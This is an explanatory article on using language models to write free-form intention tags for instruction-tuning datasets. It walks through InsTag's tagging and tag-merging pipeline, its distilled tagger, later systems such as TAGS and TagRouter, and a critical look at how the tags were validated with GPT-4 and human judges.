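# Open-vocabulary intention tagging of instruction data by language models

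## Instructions, intents and free-form tags

Intention tagging is a method for describing the datasets used to train chatbots to follow instructions. A language model reads each instruction in a dataset and writes a few short tags for it, without a fixed list to choose from. Researchers then merge the tags into a shared vocabulary and count them. A dataset that uses more of the vocabulary is considered more diverse, and one whose instructions have more tags on average is considered more complex. *#INSTAG* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) established this approach with a system called InsTag, which used the 2023 version of ChatGPT to write the tags.

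Here, an instruction is whatever the user asks of the model in one turn of a conversation. Some papers call it a query. In one published example, InsTag gave the instruction "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" the tags *food recommendation*, *quantity* and *health*. It added a one-sentence explanation for each tag: the user wants a list of breakfast foods, the list should have three entries, and the foods should be healthy.

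### Why builders want varied and demanding instructions

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text rather than to answer instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. For the breakfast instruction, the response recommends oatmeal, Greek yogurt and eggs and gives a reason for each. Training makes this response more probable after this instruction, and does the same for thousands of other pairs. Developers pay people to write the pairs, collect them from logs of real conversations, or have a stronger model generate them. The datasets vary widely in size and origin. LIMA, one of those that Lu and colleagues tagged, has 1,000 hand-curated prompts and responses, while Alpaca has 52,000 generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

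The case for diversity is that users will bring the finished chatbot all sorts of unpredictable requests. A model trained only on recipes may do badly on contracts. The case for complexity is that real requests often combine several demands. In another of InsTag's examples, a user wanted code for a blog. The code had to create, read, update and delete posts, use a particular database library, exchange data in JSON (a standard text format), handle errors and return the right status codes. Training on single-demand instructions gives a model no practice at meeting all five demands together.

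Lu and colleagues describe the value of diverse and complex data as a common belief, which was about right when they wrote. The belief had some support, and Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, cite work in which smaller, more diverse datasets produced competitive models. But they also complain that researchers rarely state what they mean by diversity. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Some creators treated size as a substitute for diversity, assuming that a big enough collection would be varied, but a million arithmetic exercises would still cover only arithmetic.

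So a builder who wants diversity needs some way to measure it, and tags look like a natural candidate because anyone can read them.

### Intent, topic and skill

The three breakfast tags are all reasonable, but they describe different kinds of things. The instruction's intent, or what the user wants, is a recommendation given as a list of three entries. Its topic is food and health. Answering it well also takes some skill, in this case enough knowledge of nutrition to pick sensible foods. In practice, researchers use the term "intention tag" for any of these.

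In the caption to the breakfast case, Lu and colleagues sort the tags into "semantics" (food, health) and "intentions" (recommendation, quantity). The tag *food recommendation* therefore belongs to both categories. None of the tags names a skill. *Quantity* is the oddest of the three tags, because without its explanation it could also be the topic of a school mathematics exercise.

A tag can also be misleading. One user asked for figures on how many patients had used telemedicine during the pandemic and how satisfied they were, and one of the resulting tags was *statistical analysis*. The tag names a skill, but the explanation beside it describes a request to add statistics to a text, which requires finding numbers, not analyzing them. This mismatch is clear from the explanation but is lost when the tags are counted without it.

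Other researchers have kept the categories apart. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a scheme for evaluating chatbots, labelled each of 1,740 test items separately for skill, domain and difficulty. A language model chose the three most essential skills from a list of 12, such as logical correctness, factuality and conciseness. It also picked from 10 domains and rated difficulty from 1 to 5 by how much expert knowledge the item required. The breakfast instruction would presumably be labelled Health, with difficulty level 1, "simple lifestyle knowledge". On a sample of 200 items, human labellers accepted 95.22% of the model's skill labels but only 81.32% of its domain labels. A single accuracy figure for a mixed list would have hidden this difference.

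Mixing intent and topic can also lead to wrong conclusions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by intent, using three labels: Asking (the user seeks information or help with a decision), Doing (the user wants the model to carry out a task) and Expressing (the user reflects or vents). In every country, a much larger share of Doing conversations than Expressing ones was in the dominant language; in Pakistan the shares were 88.6% and 73.9%. Most of this difference came from what people were talking about. When the study compared conversations within the same topic, across each country's 15 largest Expressing topics, the median gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points. It could make this comparison only because it had recorded intent and topic separately.

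The number of tags may not be a reliable measure of an instruction's complexity. The breakfast request has three tags, one each for its topic, form and purpose, while a request for a proof of a hard theorem might get only two. If so, the tag count tracks how many separable details an instruction mentions, which may or may not correlate with how hard the instruction is to answer.

### Fixed lists and free wording

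The labels Asking, Doing and Expressing form a closed vocabulary, so the tagger (the language model together with its prompt) has to pick from a predefined list. InsTag's vocabulary is open, so the tagger writes its own tags.

The main advantage of a closed list is that counts from different places are comparable. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied the same three labels to Australian messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and printed the prompt with its definitions and examples. Someone with another country's messages can reuse that prompt and compare the shares directly, without having to work out whether "Doing" in one study corresponds to "task request" in the other.

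A fixed list can only capture distinctions that its creators thought of. "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" most likely counts as Asking, because the prompt defines Asking as seeking information or advice, though the user is also requesting a small piece of work. The label then doesn't distinguish this request from a question about inflation. Expressing covers whatever is neither a request for information nor a request for a task, so unforeseen kinds of messages tend to end up there. Longer lists help, but someone still has to write them. Lu and colleagues chose open tagging because they judged a closed set too inflexible for open-ended chat and a fine-grained, handmade list impractical for large datasets.

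People who organise information knew about the problems with free wording long before language models. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computing, and found the variability "surprisingly large". The tagging websites of the 2000s let users label bookmarks and photographs however they liked. In *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, Golder and Huberman described the problems that arose. Several words can share a meaning (synonymy), and one word can have several related meanings (polysemy). People also settle on different levels of detail, so that *perl* and *javascript* are too specific for some users and *programming* is too general for others. *Personalizing Image Search Results on Flickr* (2007) gives the example of a dog expert who tags a photograph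 *beagle* while the average user tags a similar one *dog*.

A single language model writing all the tags can still use several names for much the same intent, even without a crowd of experts and amateurs to disagree. The raw tags that ChatGPT produced for InsTag included six versions of one tag, among them *information request*, *specific information request* and *request for information*. The other three named a request for "more" or "additional" information. Lu and colleagues merged all six into *information request*. That seems mostly right, although a request for *more* information is plausibly a follow-up, and a dataset builder interested in long conversations might have wanted to keep it separate. Any merging involves such decisions, and each one changes the number of tags.

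### Terms for comparing tags and models

Several standard measures come up repeatedly in research on tagging. Suppose a second tagger reads the breakfast instruction and writes *food recommendation* and *nutrition*, and that the three published tags serve as the reference. Precision is the share of the new tags that are in the reference, here one of two. Recall is the share of the reference tags that the new tagger found, one of three. F1 combines the two into a single number, their harmonic mean:

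F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.4.

That seems harsh, given how close *nutrition* is to *health*. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a word or passage, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. If *nutrition* and *health* are similar enough to count as a match, precision rises to 1, recall to two thirds and F1 to 0.8, with no change in the tags. An F1 score for free-form tags therefore means little without the matching rule. The effect is just as large in real data. When Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model to reproduce InsTag's tags, its F1 was 31.8% with exact matching and 73.4%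 when a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a match.

Where annotators choose between fixed answers, such as "correct" and "incorrect", the usual statistic is kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects the agreement between two annotators for the agreement expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. Suppose two people check 100 tags, each calls 90 of them correct, and they give the same verdict on 90. Their raw agreement is 90%, but two people who each approved 90% of tags at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Lu and colleagues computed Fleiss' kappa among their three human annotators and Cohen's kappa between the humans' majority vote and GPT-4.

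Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that rates tags or responses in place of a person. They showed it an instruction with its tags and had it list the wrong ones. LLM judges are cheap, but their quality varies widely. Ye and colleagues compared model scores for chatbot responses with human scores on 200 items and found a rank correlation of 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for the older GPT-3.5. They also note that such judges tend to favour long responses and responses in their own style. The human scores were imperfect too, because the raters drifted towards the middle of the scale and found the work tiring.

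Two benchmarks from 2023 use LLM judges to score chatbots. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks a model's answers out of ten in eight categories, including coding, writing and role-play. GPT-4 averaged 8.99, and Alpaca-13b, a small early model trained on the Alpaca data, averaged 4.53. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response to one from text-davinci-003. GPT-4's win rate was 95.3% and Alpaca-13b's was 21.9%. Both benchmarks put these two models far apart, but they can rank models in between differently. In the results that Lu and colleagues collected, OpenChat-13b-v1 scored lower than Vicuna-13b-v1.1 on MT-Bench (5.22 against 6.31) but higher on AlpacaEval (80.9% against 70.4%). An improvement on one benchmark alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model got better.

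### When would a count be a measurement?

Zhao and colleagues, like Nguyen and Ploeger, borrow two requirements from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as self-esteem. A measure should be reliable, giving consistent results when repeated, and valid, capturing what it is supposed to capture.

Validity is harder, partly because diversity has several components. Ecologists distinguish richness, the number of species in a habitat, from evenness, how balanced their numbers are, and Nguyen and Ploeger suggest the same distinction for text. The share of a tag vocabulary that a dataset covers measures richness. A dataset of 10,000 breakfast requests plus one instruction for every other tag in the vocabulary would have complete coverage, but few people would call it diverse. Adding data can also never lower coverage.

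Tags have an advantage over the main alternative, which is to embed every instruction and compute the distances between them. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that such distances show how similar the items are but not what is missing. A builder with a list of tags can look for the ones a dataset lacks. However, an open vocabulary contains only tags that turned up in the data, so if a kind of request is absent from every dataset in the pool, it has no tag and the builder will not notice that it is missing.

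Researchers disagree about how to validate a measure of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested how well 11 existing diversity metrics correlated with the performance of models trained on differently selected data. Zhao and colleagues are wary of this kind of test because a model's score can rise when it learns a shortcut, even if its data is no more diverse. Who is right depends on the measure's purpose. A developer who wants a better chatbot can reasonably use any metric that predicts one, but the claim that one dataset is more diverse than another needs evidence that doesn't depend on benchmark scores.

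For tag counts to measure a dataset, repeating the tagging should give each instruction much the same tags, and using a different but equally sensible prompt or model should not change how datasets rank. Tags that remain separate after merging should have different meanings. A count should rise because instructions contain more requests, or more kinds of request, not because there are more instructions or because the tagger split one request into three tags.

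## How a tagging pipeline works, step by step

Lu and colleagues ran InsTag on 17 public fine-tuning datasets, which included real chatbot conversations, exercises generated from templates, and mathematics and programming problems. ChatGPT tagged every instruction, and fairly ordinary text-processing steps then cleaned up the tags.

### Tagging one query at a time

Lu and colleagues use a short prompt to tell ChatGPT that it is a tagging system, give it one instruction, and request tags for the instruction's main intentions, with a brief explanation of each. The answer must be in English and formatted as JSON so that a program can read it. The prompt has no list of permitted tags, only two sample names, *Spelling and Grammar Check* and *Cosplay*. It requests "coarse-grained" tags, although Lu and colleagues call the resulting tags fine-grained throughout. They also mention few-shot examples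 (sample inputs with the desired outputs), but the published template includes no examples beyond the two names and the JSON format, so repeating their tagging exactly may require examples that they didn't publish.

Lu and colleagues ask the model to explain each tag because they expect that having to justify the tags will improve them, and because explanations make the tags easier to check. The second reason is clearly right, but the first is an assumption, since they report no comparison with tags written without explanations.

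One of their published cases comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. It opens with the blog request described earlier: "Write flask routes for blog posts that implement CRUD". Flask is a Python toolkit for building websites, and CRUD stands for creating, reading, updating and deleting records. Later in the conversation, the user asks for "try except" blocks, Python's way of catching errors, in the code that the chatbot has written. Five tags appear beside these two queries:

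- *Web Development*, because writing Flask routes is a web development task
- *CRUD operation*, because the user wants to manage data in a database
- *JSON data format*, because data has to arrive and leave as JSON
- *Error Handling*, because the user asks for appropriate error handling
- *Code Modification*, with the explanation for *Error Handling* repeated word for word

The first four tags fit the opening request, and *Code Modification* presumably belongs to the follow-up. The explanation for that tag doesn't mention modifying anything, so either ChatGPT repeated itself or the figure contains a mistake.

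Even in this showcase, the tags don't match the user's demands one to one. The opening request makes five demands. The database library has no tag, and neither do the status codes unless *Error Handling* covers them. *Web Development* describes the whole job rather than any one demand. It is therefore partly a coincidence that the number of tags, four, is close to the number of demands.

ChatGPT tagged each query in a conversation separately, using a template with room for only one query. Its input for the follow-up would therefore have included the request to change "the above code" but not the code itself. ChatGPT could infer that the user wanted a modification, but not that the code ran a website. A long conversation about one website could be tagged *web development* once and *code modification* ten times.

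The tag count also depends on the unit. In their fine-tuning experiments, Lu and colleagues plot the average number of tags per session (conversation) instead of per query, so a conversation can have many tags even if every turn in it is simple.

### From 100,000 raw tags to 6,587

ChatGPT probably produced over 100,000 distinct raw tags for the 17 datasets, since Lu and colleagues start their published sequence of counts with that figure. However, they also wrote in the first version of their paper, in August 2023, that there were over 12,000 original tags, and they kept both figures in the final version without reconciling them. The first normalization step left 8,541 tags, so it discarded more than 91% of the vocabulary if there were over 100,000 raw tags, but only about 29% if there were 12,000.

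This first step, *frequency filtering*, counts how often each tag occurs across all the datasets and drops any that occurs fewer than 20 times. Lu and colleagues treat the threshold as adjustable because a sensible value depends on the amount of data. Filtering accounts for about 98% of the total reduction from InsTag's initial 100,000 tags, and later merging accounts for the other 2%. Some of the deleted tags were presumably unusual wordings of common intentions, and others named rare subjects, but the published counts don't separate the two.

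The second step, *rule aggregation*, merges tags that differ only in form. A program puts every tag in lower case, replaces special characters with spaces and applies stemming, which cuts words down to a common root. A standard English stemmer reduces both *retrieval* and *retrieve* to *retriev*, so *Information Retrieval*, *information_retrieval* and *information retrieve* become one tag. The published vocabulary contains whole words, so the program must convert the roots back into readable tags at some point. This step reduced the number of tags from 8,541 to 7,157.

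Stemming can't merge *information request* with *request for information*, because the words come in a different order. The third step, *semantic aggregation*, handles such cases with embeddings from PhraseBERT, a model built for short phrases. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups tags whose embeddings lie close together. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, which suits an open vocabulary. DBSCAN starts from tags within a set distance of each other and extends each group through neighbouring tags, so two tags that aren't close can still end up in the same group if a chain of intermediate tags connects them. For example, *information request* might join *request for additional information* through *request for information*.

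Lu and colleagues' DBSCAN step most likely used a maximum cosine distance of 0.05, equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. They report the setting as a "minimum semantic similarity" of 0.05, but this can't be literally correct, because a similarity threshold that low would merge most of the vocabulary into one tag. DBSCAN also normally takes a maximum distance, and the step removed only 570 tags, leaving 6,587, which is consistent with the stricter threshold.

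The final step, *association aggregation*, looks for tags that nearly always occur together. Lu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to write such groups for mathematics and programming queries, for example *loop* with *for loop*. If both tags describe the same thing, each query that has them counts as more complex than it is. Two quantities determine whether tags A and B belong together:

support(A, B) = number of instructions tagged with both A and B

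confidence(A → B) = support(A, B) / number of instructions tagged with A

Lu and colleagues required a support of at least 40 and a confidence of at least 99%. Their 6,587 tags form about 21.7 million possible pairs, so they used FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds frequent combinations without testing each candidate in turn. It produced 1,772 rules. In one of their examples, *mathematics* and *math problem* become *mathematics*, the more general tag, but in another, *loop* and *for loop* become *for loop*, the more specific one. They don't explain how they chose which tag to keep.

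A confidence of 99% is strict, but it doesn't show why two tags occur together. Lu and colleagues name two possible causes, ChatGPT's habits and the makeup of the data. FLAN, one of the 17 datasets, consists of language-processing tasks written from templates. If a template always includes requests for both a translation and a summary, the two tags will occur together even though they describe separate requests, and merging them would remove a real distinction.

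### Five tags worked through

Suppose ChatGPT has tagged a large dataset and five of its raw tags concern mathematics. The numbers are invented except for the thresholds, which come from InsTag, with the similarity threshold interpreted as 0.95.

| Raw tag | Instructions | After filtering | After rules | After clustering | After association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | 3,000 | *Mathematics* | *mathematics* | *mathematics* | *mathematics* |
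| *mathematical* | 40 | *mathematical* | *mathematics* | *mathematics* | *mathematics* |
| *maths* | 60 | *maths* | *maths* | *mathematics* | *mathematics* |
| *math problem* | 200 | *math problem* | *math problem* | *math problem* | *mathematics* |
| *Pell equation* | 7 | dropped | – | – | – |

*Pell equation*, a type of equation in number theory, occurs only seven times, so filtering removes it. *Mathematics* and *mathematical* have the same root, so the rules merge them. *Maths* has a different root, but if its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that of *mathematics*, clustering merges them too. *Mathematics* now covers 3,100 instructions, assuming that no instruction had more than one of the variants.

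*Math problem* isn't similar enough to join them, but 199 of its 200 instructions also have the tag *mathematics*. The support is 199 and the confidence is 199/200, or 99.5%, so the pair passes both thresholds and the pipeline merges it into *mathematics*. The confidence from *mathematics* to *math problem* is 199/3,100, about 6%, because most mathematics instructions in this dataset don't have the tag *math problem*.

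One instruction asks for the smallest whole-number solution of the Pell equation x² − 61y² = 1. ChatGPT tagged it *Mathematics*, *math problem* and *Pell equation*. Normalization reduced these three tags to one, *mathematics*, so the instruction can no longer be distinguished by its tags from a request to add two fractions. Dropping *math problem* was reasonable because it added nothing, but *Pell equation* was the most informative of the three tags.

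The order of the steps also matters. If *Pell equation* had occurred 12 times and *pell_equation* 11 times, filtering would have removed both, although the rules would have combined them into one tag with 23 occurrences. Merging first would avoid this, but it would require processing a much larger list of tags.

Association rules probably affect the tag counts of individual instructions more than the size of the vocabulary. Lu and colleagues give no vocabulary count after this step, but four of their datasets, which they later pooled for training experiments, still had 6,398 distinct tags between them. If that figure comes from fully normalized tags, the 1,772 rules removed at most 189 of the 6,587 tags. In the invented example, a program that rewrites only the instructions with both tags would leave *math problem* on the one instruction where it appears alone, so the tag would remain in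 the vocabulary.

### Training InsTagger to do the tagging

Using ChatGPT to tag every new dataset is expensive, and some users can't send their data to an outside company. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, InsTagger, to reproduce ChatGPT's tags, a method known as distillation. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on queries paired with their tags and ChatGPT's explanations. They included the explanations because they expected them to improve the tagging.

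They set aside 1,000 of the 773,511 samples at random for validation. They trained in batches of 512 for a single pass through the data, or roughly 1,500 updates of the model. More than one pass led to overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse at new ones.

Lu and colleagues trained InsTagger on the normalized tags, so it learned some of the normalization along with the tagging. For example, it saw only the merged form of *information request*, whereas training on the raw tags would have taught it to write all six variants. InsTagger still generates free text, so it can write a tag that isn't in the vocabulary of 6,587. This is one reason its exact-match F1 was much lower than its score with approximate matching.

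Tags lost in the pipeline are also missing from InsTagger's training data. Since filtering removed *Pell equation*, a distilled tagger would get no examples of it, even if the original tagger had used it correctly every time.

### What later taggers read and what they are asked for

Later pipelines kept the basic sequence of free tagging followed by merging, but used the tags for different purposes. *TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used them to group similar training examples, so that a model could compare the examples in each group and pick the best. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tagged about 7 million examples to find rare and demanding instructions, then generated a new dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, from them. *TAGROUTER* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced TagRouter, which tags a user's query to decide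 which of several chatbots should answer it. The most recent of these papers, *From Tags to Trees* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), introduced TAGS, which selects training data using very specific tags.

| Pipeline | Original tagger | What it reads | What the tags should name | Distilled tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsTag | ChatGPT (2023) | One query | Intentions | LLaMA-2 7B |
| TACOS | GPT-4o | Instruction and response | Fine-grained intentions | None reported |
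| Infinity Instruct Subject | Qwen2.5-72B | Whole dialogue | Knowledge and skills needed | None reported |
| TagRouter | ERNIE-4.0-Turbo | One query | Features of the query | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| TAGS | o4-mini, as tagger and checker | Instruction | Specific concepts | Qwen3-8B |

Pipelines differ most in whether the tagger reads the response. For Infinity Instruct Subject, Du et al. joined all of a dialogue's queries and responses into one string and asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, what knowledge and skills the assistant needed to complete it. He et al. extended an earlier tagging prompt and had GPT-4o annotate instruction-response pairs, although elsewhere they describe the tags as belonging to the human queries.

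A response can contain useful evidence about the instruction. A one-line puzzle may look trivial until the solution turns out to need three pages of algebra, and a follow-up such as "add this to the above code" makes sense only with the rest of the conversation. But tagging with the response makes the tags depend partly on who answered. The same instruction could get different tags in two datasets because one chatbot solved it with a program and another with a formula. This is fine for choosing complete training examples, since the model will train on the response as well, but it is a drawback when comparing the instructions in two datasets, because a difference in tags might come entirely from the answers. Chen and colleagues had to tag without responses because a router has to decide before any response exists.

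Asking about skills also changes what the tags mean. For the breakfast request, a tagger asked for the abilities behind the answer would more likely write something like *nutritional knowledge* than *food recommendation*, and might not mention the three entries. Du and colleagues illustrate their approach with a school problem in which someone has walked 8 meters, three-eighths of a journey, and wants to know how far is left. The expected labels are *Mathematical Ability* and *Logical Reasoning*. Neither label is specific to distances or fractions, so a dataset of thousands of variations on this problem would get much the same tags as a mixed collection of mathematics exercises.

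It is unclear how open this tagging was. Du and colleagues describe free tags that had to be merged because the model used different expressions for the same skill, and they ended up with 21,378 fine-grained tags in addition to a set of broad domains. But the prompt they print for this step lists categories and forbids any other answer. A closed list is unlikely to have produced 21,378 tags, so they may have printed the wrong prompt or a simplified one. Either way, readers can't reproduce the fine-grained tags with the printed prompt.

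Niu and colleagues wanted more specific tags than InsTag's. They object that a label such as *Math* can't distinguish matrix decomposition from linear equations, and that InsTag's tagger misses the particular entities and constraints in complicated instructions. Calling InsTag coarse is a little unfair, since its tags include *for loop*, though its prompt did specify coarse tags. A drawback of specific tags is that there are more ways to word them. Niu and colleagues found *Value-to-Index Mapping* and *Index-based count computation* used for similar concepts, and arranged their tags in a tree to group such variants.

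Their pipeline also includes a review step. OpenAI's o4-mini writes tags for an instruction, then reviews them under a separate prompt and suggests improvements. This cycle runs for at most three rounds. It should catch careless omissions and vague tags, but it is less likely to catch real misunderstandings, because the same model does both jobs and could easily repeat a misreading. InsTag had no such review during tagging; Lu and colleagues checked only a sample afterwards.

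Reviewing every tag of a large dataset in this way would be costly, so Niu and colleagues applied it to 53,000 samples, about 7% of the number used for InsTagger, and trained Qwen3-8B on the results. 50,000 of the samples covered a range of core subjects, and the other 3,000 were complicated instructions they had picked by hand. They acknowledge that the cost of the commercial model kept the set small and that they couldn't test whether more data would help. Unlike InsTagger, their distilled tagger outputs specific tags that haven't been merged, so each new dataset still needs the merging step.

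For TagRouter, Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller tagger, a 0.5-billion-parameter model called TagGenerator. They had Baidu's ERNIE-4.0-Turbo tag queries from a set of 95,559 that customers had sent to Baidu's chatbot service, then trained TagGenerator on a sample of the results. A few tags were far more common than the rest, and a model trained on such data tends to overuse them, so they sampled queries with rare tags more often. They found that keeping 30% of the data worked best for routing. The finished tagger takes up about 500 megabytes.

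The number of raw tags varied widely between these systems. ERNIE generated 14,352 distinct tags for the Baidu queries, about one for every seven queries. GPT-4o generated over 50,000 for the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, almost one new tag per instruction, and normalization cut these to under 6,000. The models, prompts and languages all differed, and any of them could have affected how freely the tagger produced new wordings, so these counts don't show that Alpaca is seven times as varied as real customer traffic.

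TagRouter adds a step when it is in use. If TagGenerator writes a tag that isn't among the 1,601 in the normalized vocabulary, the system uses PhraseBERT to replace it with the most similar tag that is. The vocabulary is therefore open only while the developers build the system. This suits a router, which has performance scores only for tags in that vocabulary. In an audit of a new dataset, however, the step would hide the new kinds of request that the auditor is looking for, because each would get the nearest old tag.

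## Do judges find the tags correct?

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 check 4,000 samples of InsTag's output. It checked half for precision, meaning that no tag on an instruction is wrong, and half for consistency, meaning that a tag has the same meaning on every instruction where it appears. GPT-4 accepted 96.1% of the precision cases and 86.6% of the consistency cases. Three people also checked 40 of the cases, and at least two of them accepted each one.

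InsTag probably wrote few plainly wrong tags, but these tests couldn't detect tags that it left out. InsTagger, the smaller model trained on InsTag's output, had a precision of only 25% in a different evaluation in January 2026. Most of the gap between that result and the earlier ones seems to come from a different definition of a correct tag.

### The two tasks

In a precision case, GPT-4 received an instruction with its tags and had to list the incorrect ones. One wrong tag failed the whole case, so this measure is stricter than the usual precision, which is the share of individual tags that are correct. If every instruction had four tags and errors were independent, a pass rate of 96.1% would mean about 99% of individual tags were correct (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96).

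In each consistency case, GPT-4 saw a tag with a random set of instructions that carried it, and had to list any where the tag meant something different. *Quantity*, the ambiguous tag from the breakfast request, might fail this test. The pass rate depends on the number of instructions in each set, which Lu and colleagues don't report. If GPT-4 objected to 1% of instructions at random, 95% of tags would pass with sets of five but only 82% with sets of twenty. The 86.6% pass rate is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing it directly with the 96.1% makes little sense.

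GPT-4 judged the tags after normalization. Filtering had already deleted the rare tags, presumably including many odd ones, so the scores measure the finished pipeline's output. ChatGPT's raw tags could have scored lower.

With 2,000 cases per task, the margin of sampling error is only about 1 percentage point for precision and 1.5 for consistency. The bigger uncertainty is whether GPT-4's verdicts were right. GPT-4 and ChatGPT came from the same company and may have misread some cases in the same way. Lu and colleagues tested the verdicts by comparing them with human judgments and by planting errors to see whether the judges would detect them.

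| | Precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted, real cases | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 accepted, planted errors | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Human majority accepted, real cases | 100% | 100% |
| Human majority accepted, planted errors | 0% | 14.3% |
| Agreement among humans (Fleiss' κ) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Agreement of human majority with GPT-4 (Cohen's κ) | 0.92 | 0.75 |

### What 40 human verdicts can support

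If the 40 cases split evenly between the two tasks, the human majority accepted 20 out of 20 on each. The true acceptance rate could still be as low as about 86%, since 20 acceptances in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the human result for precision is consistent with both an excellent tagger and one that makes a mistake on about one instruction in seven. For consistency, the humans' 100% and GPT-4's 86.6% are just about compatible, given only 20 cases.

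Lu and colleagues describe the agreement between the humans and GPT-4 as solid, but the kappa values of 0.92 and 0.75 can't come from the 40 real cases alone. Suppose GPT-4 accepted 19 of the 20 precision cases. The human majority accepted all 20, so the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance would both be 95%, and kappa would be zero. If GPT-4 accepted all 20, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

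The same problem affects agreement among the three human annotators. If the majority accepted every case, at most one annotator objected to each, so Fleiss' kappa can't be above zero. For example, if 6 of the 20 cases each had one objection, pairs of annotators would agree 80% of the time, slightly less than the 82% expected by chance.

The most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues computed kappa over the real and planted cases together, though they don't say so. GPT-4 accepted 96.1% of real precision cases and rejected 93.9% of planted ones, so if there were equally many of each, it would agree with the humans about 95% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, which makes kappa 0.90, close to the reported 0.92. A similar estimate for consistency gives about 0.67 against the reported 0.75, a reasonable match for such small samples.

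If this inference is right, the 0.92 is mostly evidence that GPT-4 and the humans could both recognize planted errors. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree about a doubtful real tag, such as *statistical analysis* for the user who wanted telemedicine figures added to a text. The human majority never objected in the real cases, so GPT-4 disagreed with the majority whenever it objected to one.

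The agreement of 0.47 among the human annotators also looks odd beside their perfect precision scores. If real and planted cases were evenly mixed, it implies that one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two on about 40% of cases. One careless annotator could explain this, but judging whether a tag is correct may also be less clear-cut than the majority votes of 100% and 0% suggest.

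### Planted errors

Lu and colleagues planted precision errors by replacing some tags with others of similar meaning, and consistency errors by swapping in instructions that didn't fit the tag. GPT-4 wrongly accepted only 6.1% of the altered precision cases and 7.8% of the altered consistency cases. This is the strongest part of the validation because it shows that GPT-4 didn't approve nearly everything.

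It also allows a rough correction to GPT-4's finding that 3.9% of real instructions had a wrong tag. If GPT-4 missed real errors as rarely as planted ones, and never rejected a good tag, the true share would be about 4.2%. Real errors are probably harder to spot, since the tags ChatGPT wrote for an instruction tend to be plausible even when wrong. But even if GPT-4 missed half of them, only about 8% of instructions would have a wrong tag, so InsTag's precision by this definition was probably above 90%. The consistency estimate is less certain. If GPT-4 missed half of the real problems there, about 27% of the tested tags would have inconsistent meanings.

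How hard the planted errors are to spot also matters, and Lu and colleagues give no examples. Replacing *health* with *medicine* on the breakfast request would create an obvious mistake, but replacing it with *nutrition* would create none, and a judge would be right to accept it.

They conclude that humans judge precision better and GPT-4 judges consistency better. The human figure behind the second claim is 14.3%. It can't come from 20 cases, where each case is worth 5 percentage points, but it fits 1 out of 7, 2 out of 14 or 3 out of 21. If there were seven planted cases, the humans' apparent weakness at consistency is due to one wrong verdict.

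### Vague tags and missing tags

InsTag's two tests don't measure how informative its tags are. A tagger that gave every instruction only the tag *user request* would score 100% on both, because the tag would never be wrong and its meaning would never change, but it would be useless for comparing datasets. InsTag's actual tags were much more informative than this.

The tests also didn't penalize omissions. GPT-4 was asked to list incorrect tags and had no way to report a missing one. The planted precision errors were all replacements, so they don't show whether a judge would have noticed a deletion. The tags for the blog request could all pass the precision test even though they omit the database library.

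This matters because InsTag measures complexity by counting tags. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may not have produced every possible tag and that normalization removed some. They suggest this partly explains why small differences in tag count had no clear relationship with the scores of the models they trained. Comparisons between datasets would still work if the tagger missed the same share of tags in each, but it seems more likely to miss tags in long instructions with many demands, which would make complex datasets look simpler than they are.

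The consistency test is similarly limited, since it can detect one tag with two meanings but not two tags with the same meaning. *Information request* and *request for information* could each be consistent and still add two entries to the vocabulary for one intention.

### A harsher evaluation

Niu and colleagues did try to measure omissions. Their evaluation, called TaggerEval, consists of 100 samples from various domains and uses reference tags, which serve as the right answers. The judge is GPT-4.1, which gives a yes or no verdict on each tag for three properties:

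- *Coverage* is the share of reference tags that the generated tags include.
- *Precision* is the share of generated tags that are accurate.
- *Fineness* is the share of generated tags that name a specific concept. *Quick Sort* qualifies, but *Sorting Algorithms* doesn't.

They compared InsTagger with their own tagger, in versions with and without o4-mini's review step, which they call the critic.

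| | Coverage | Precision | Fineness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsTagger | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| TAGS tagger without critic | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| TAGS tagger with critic | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
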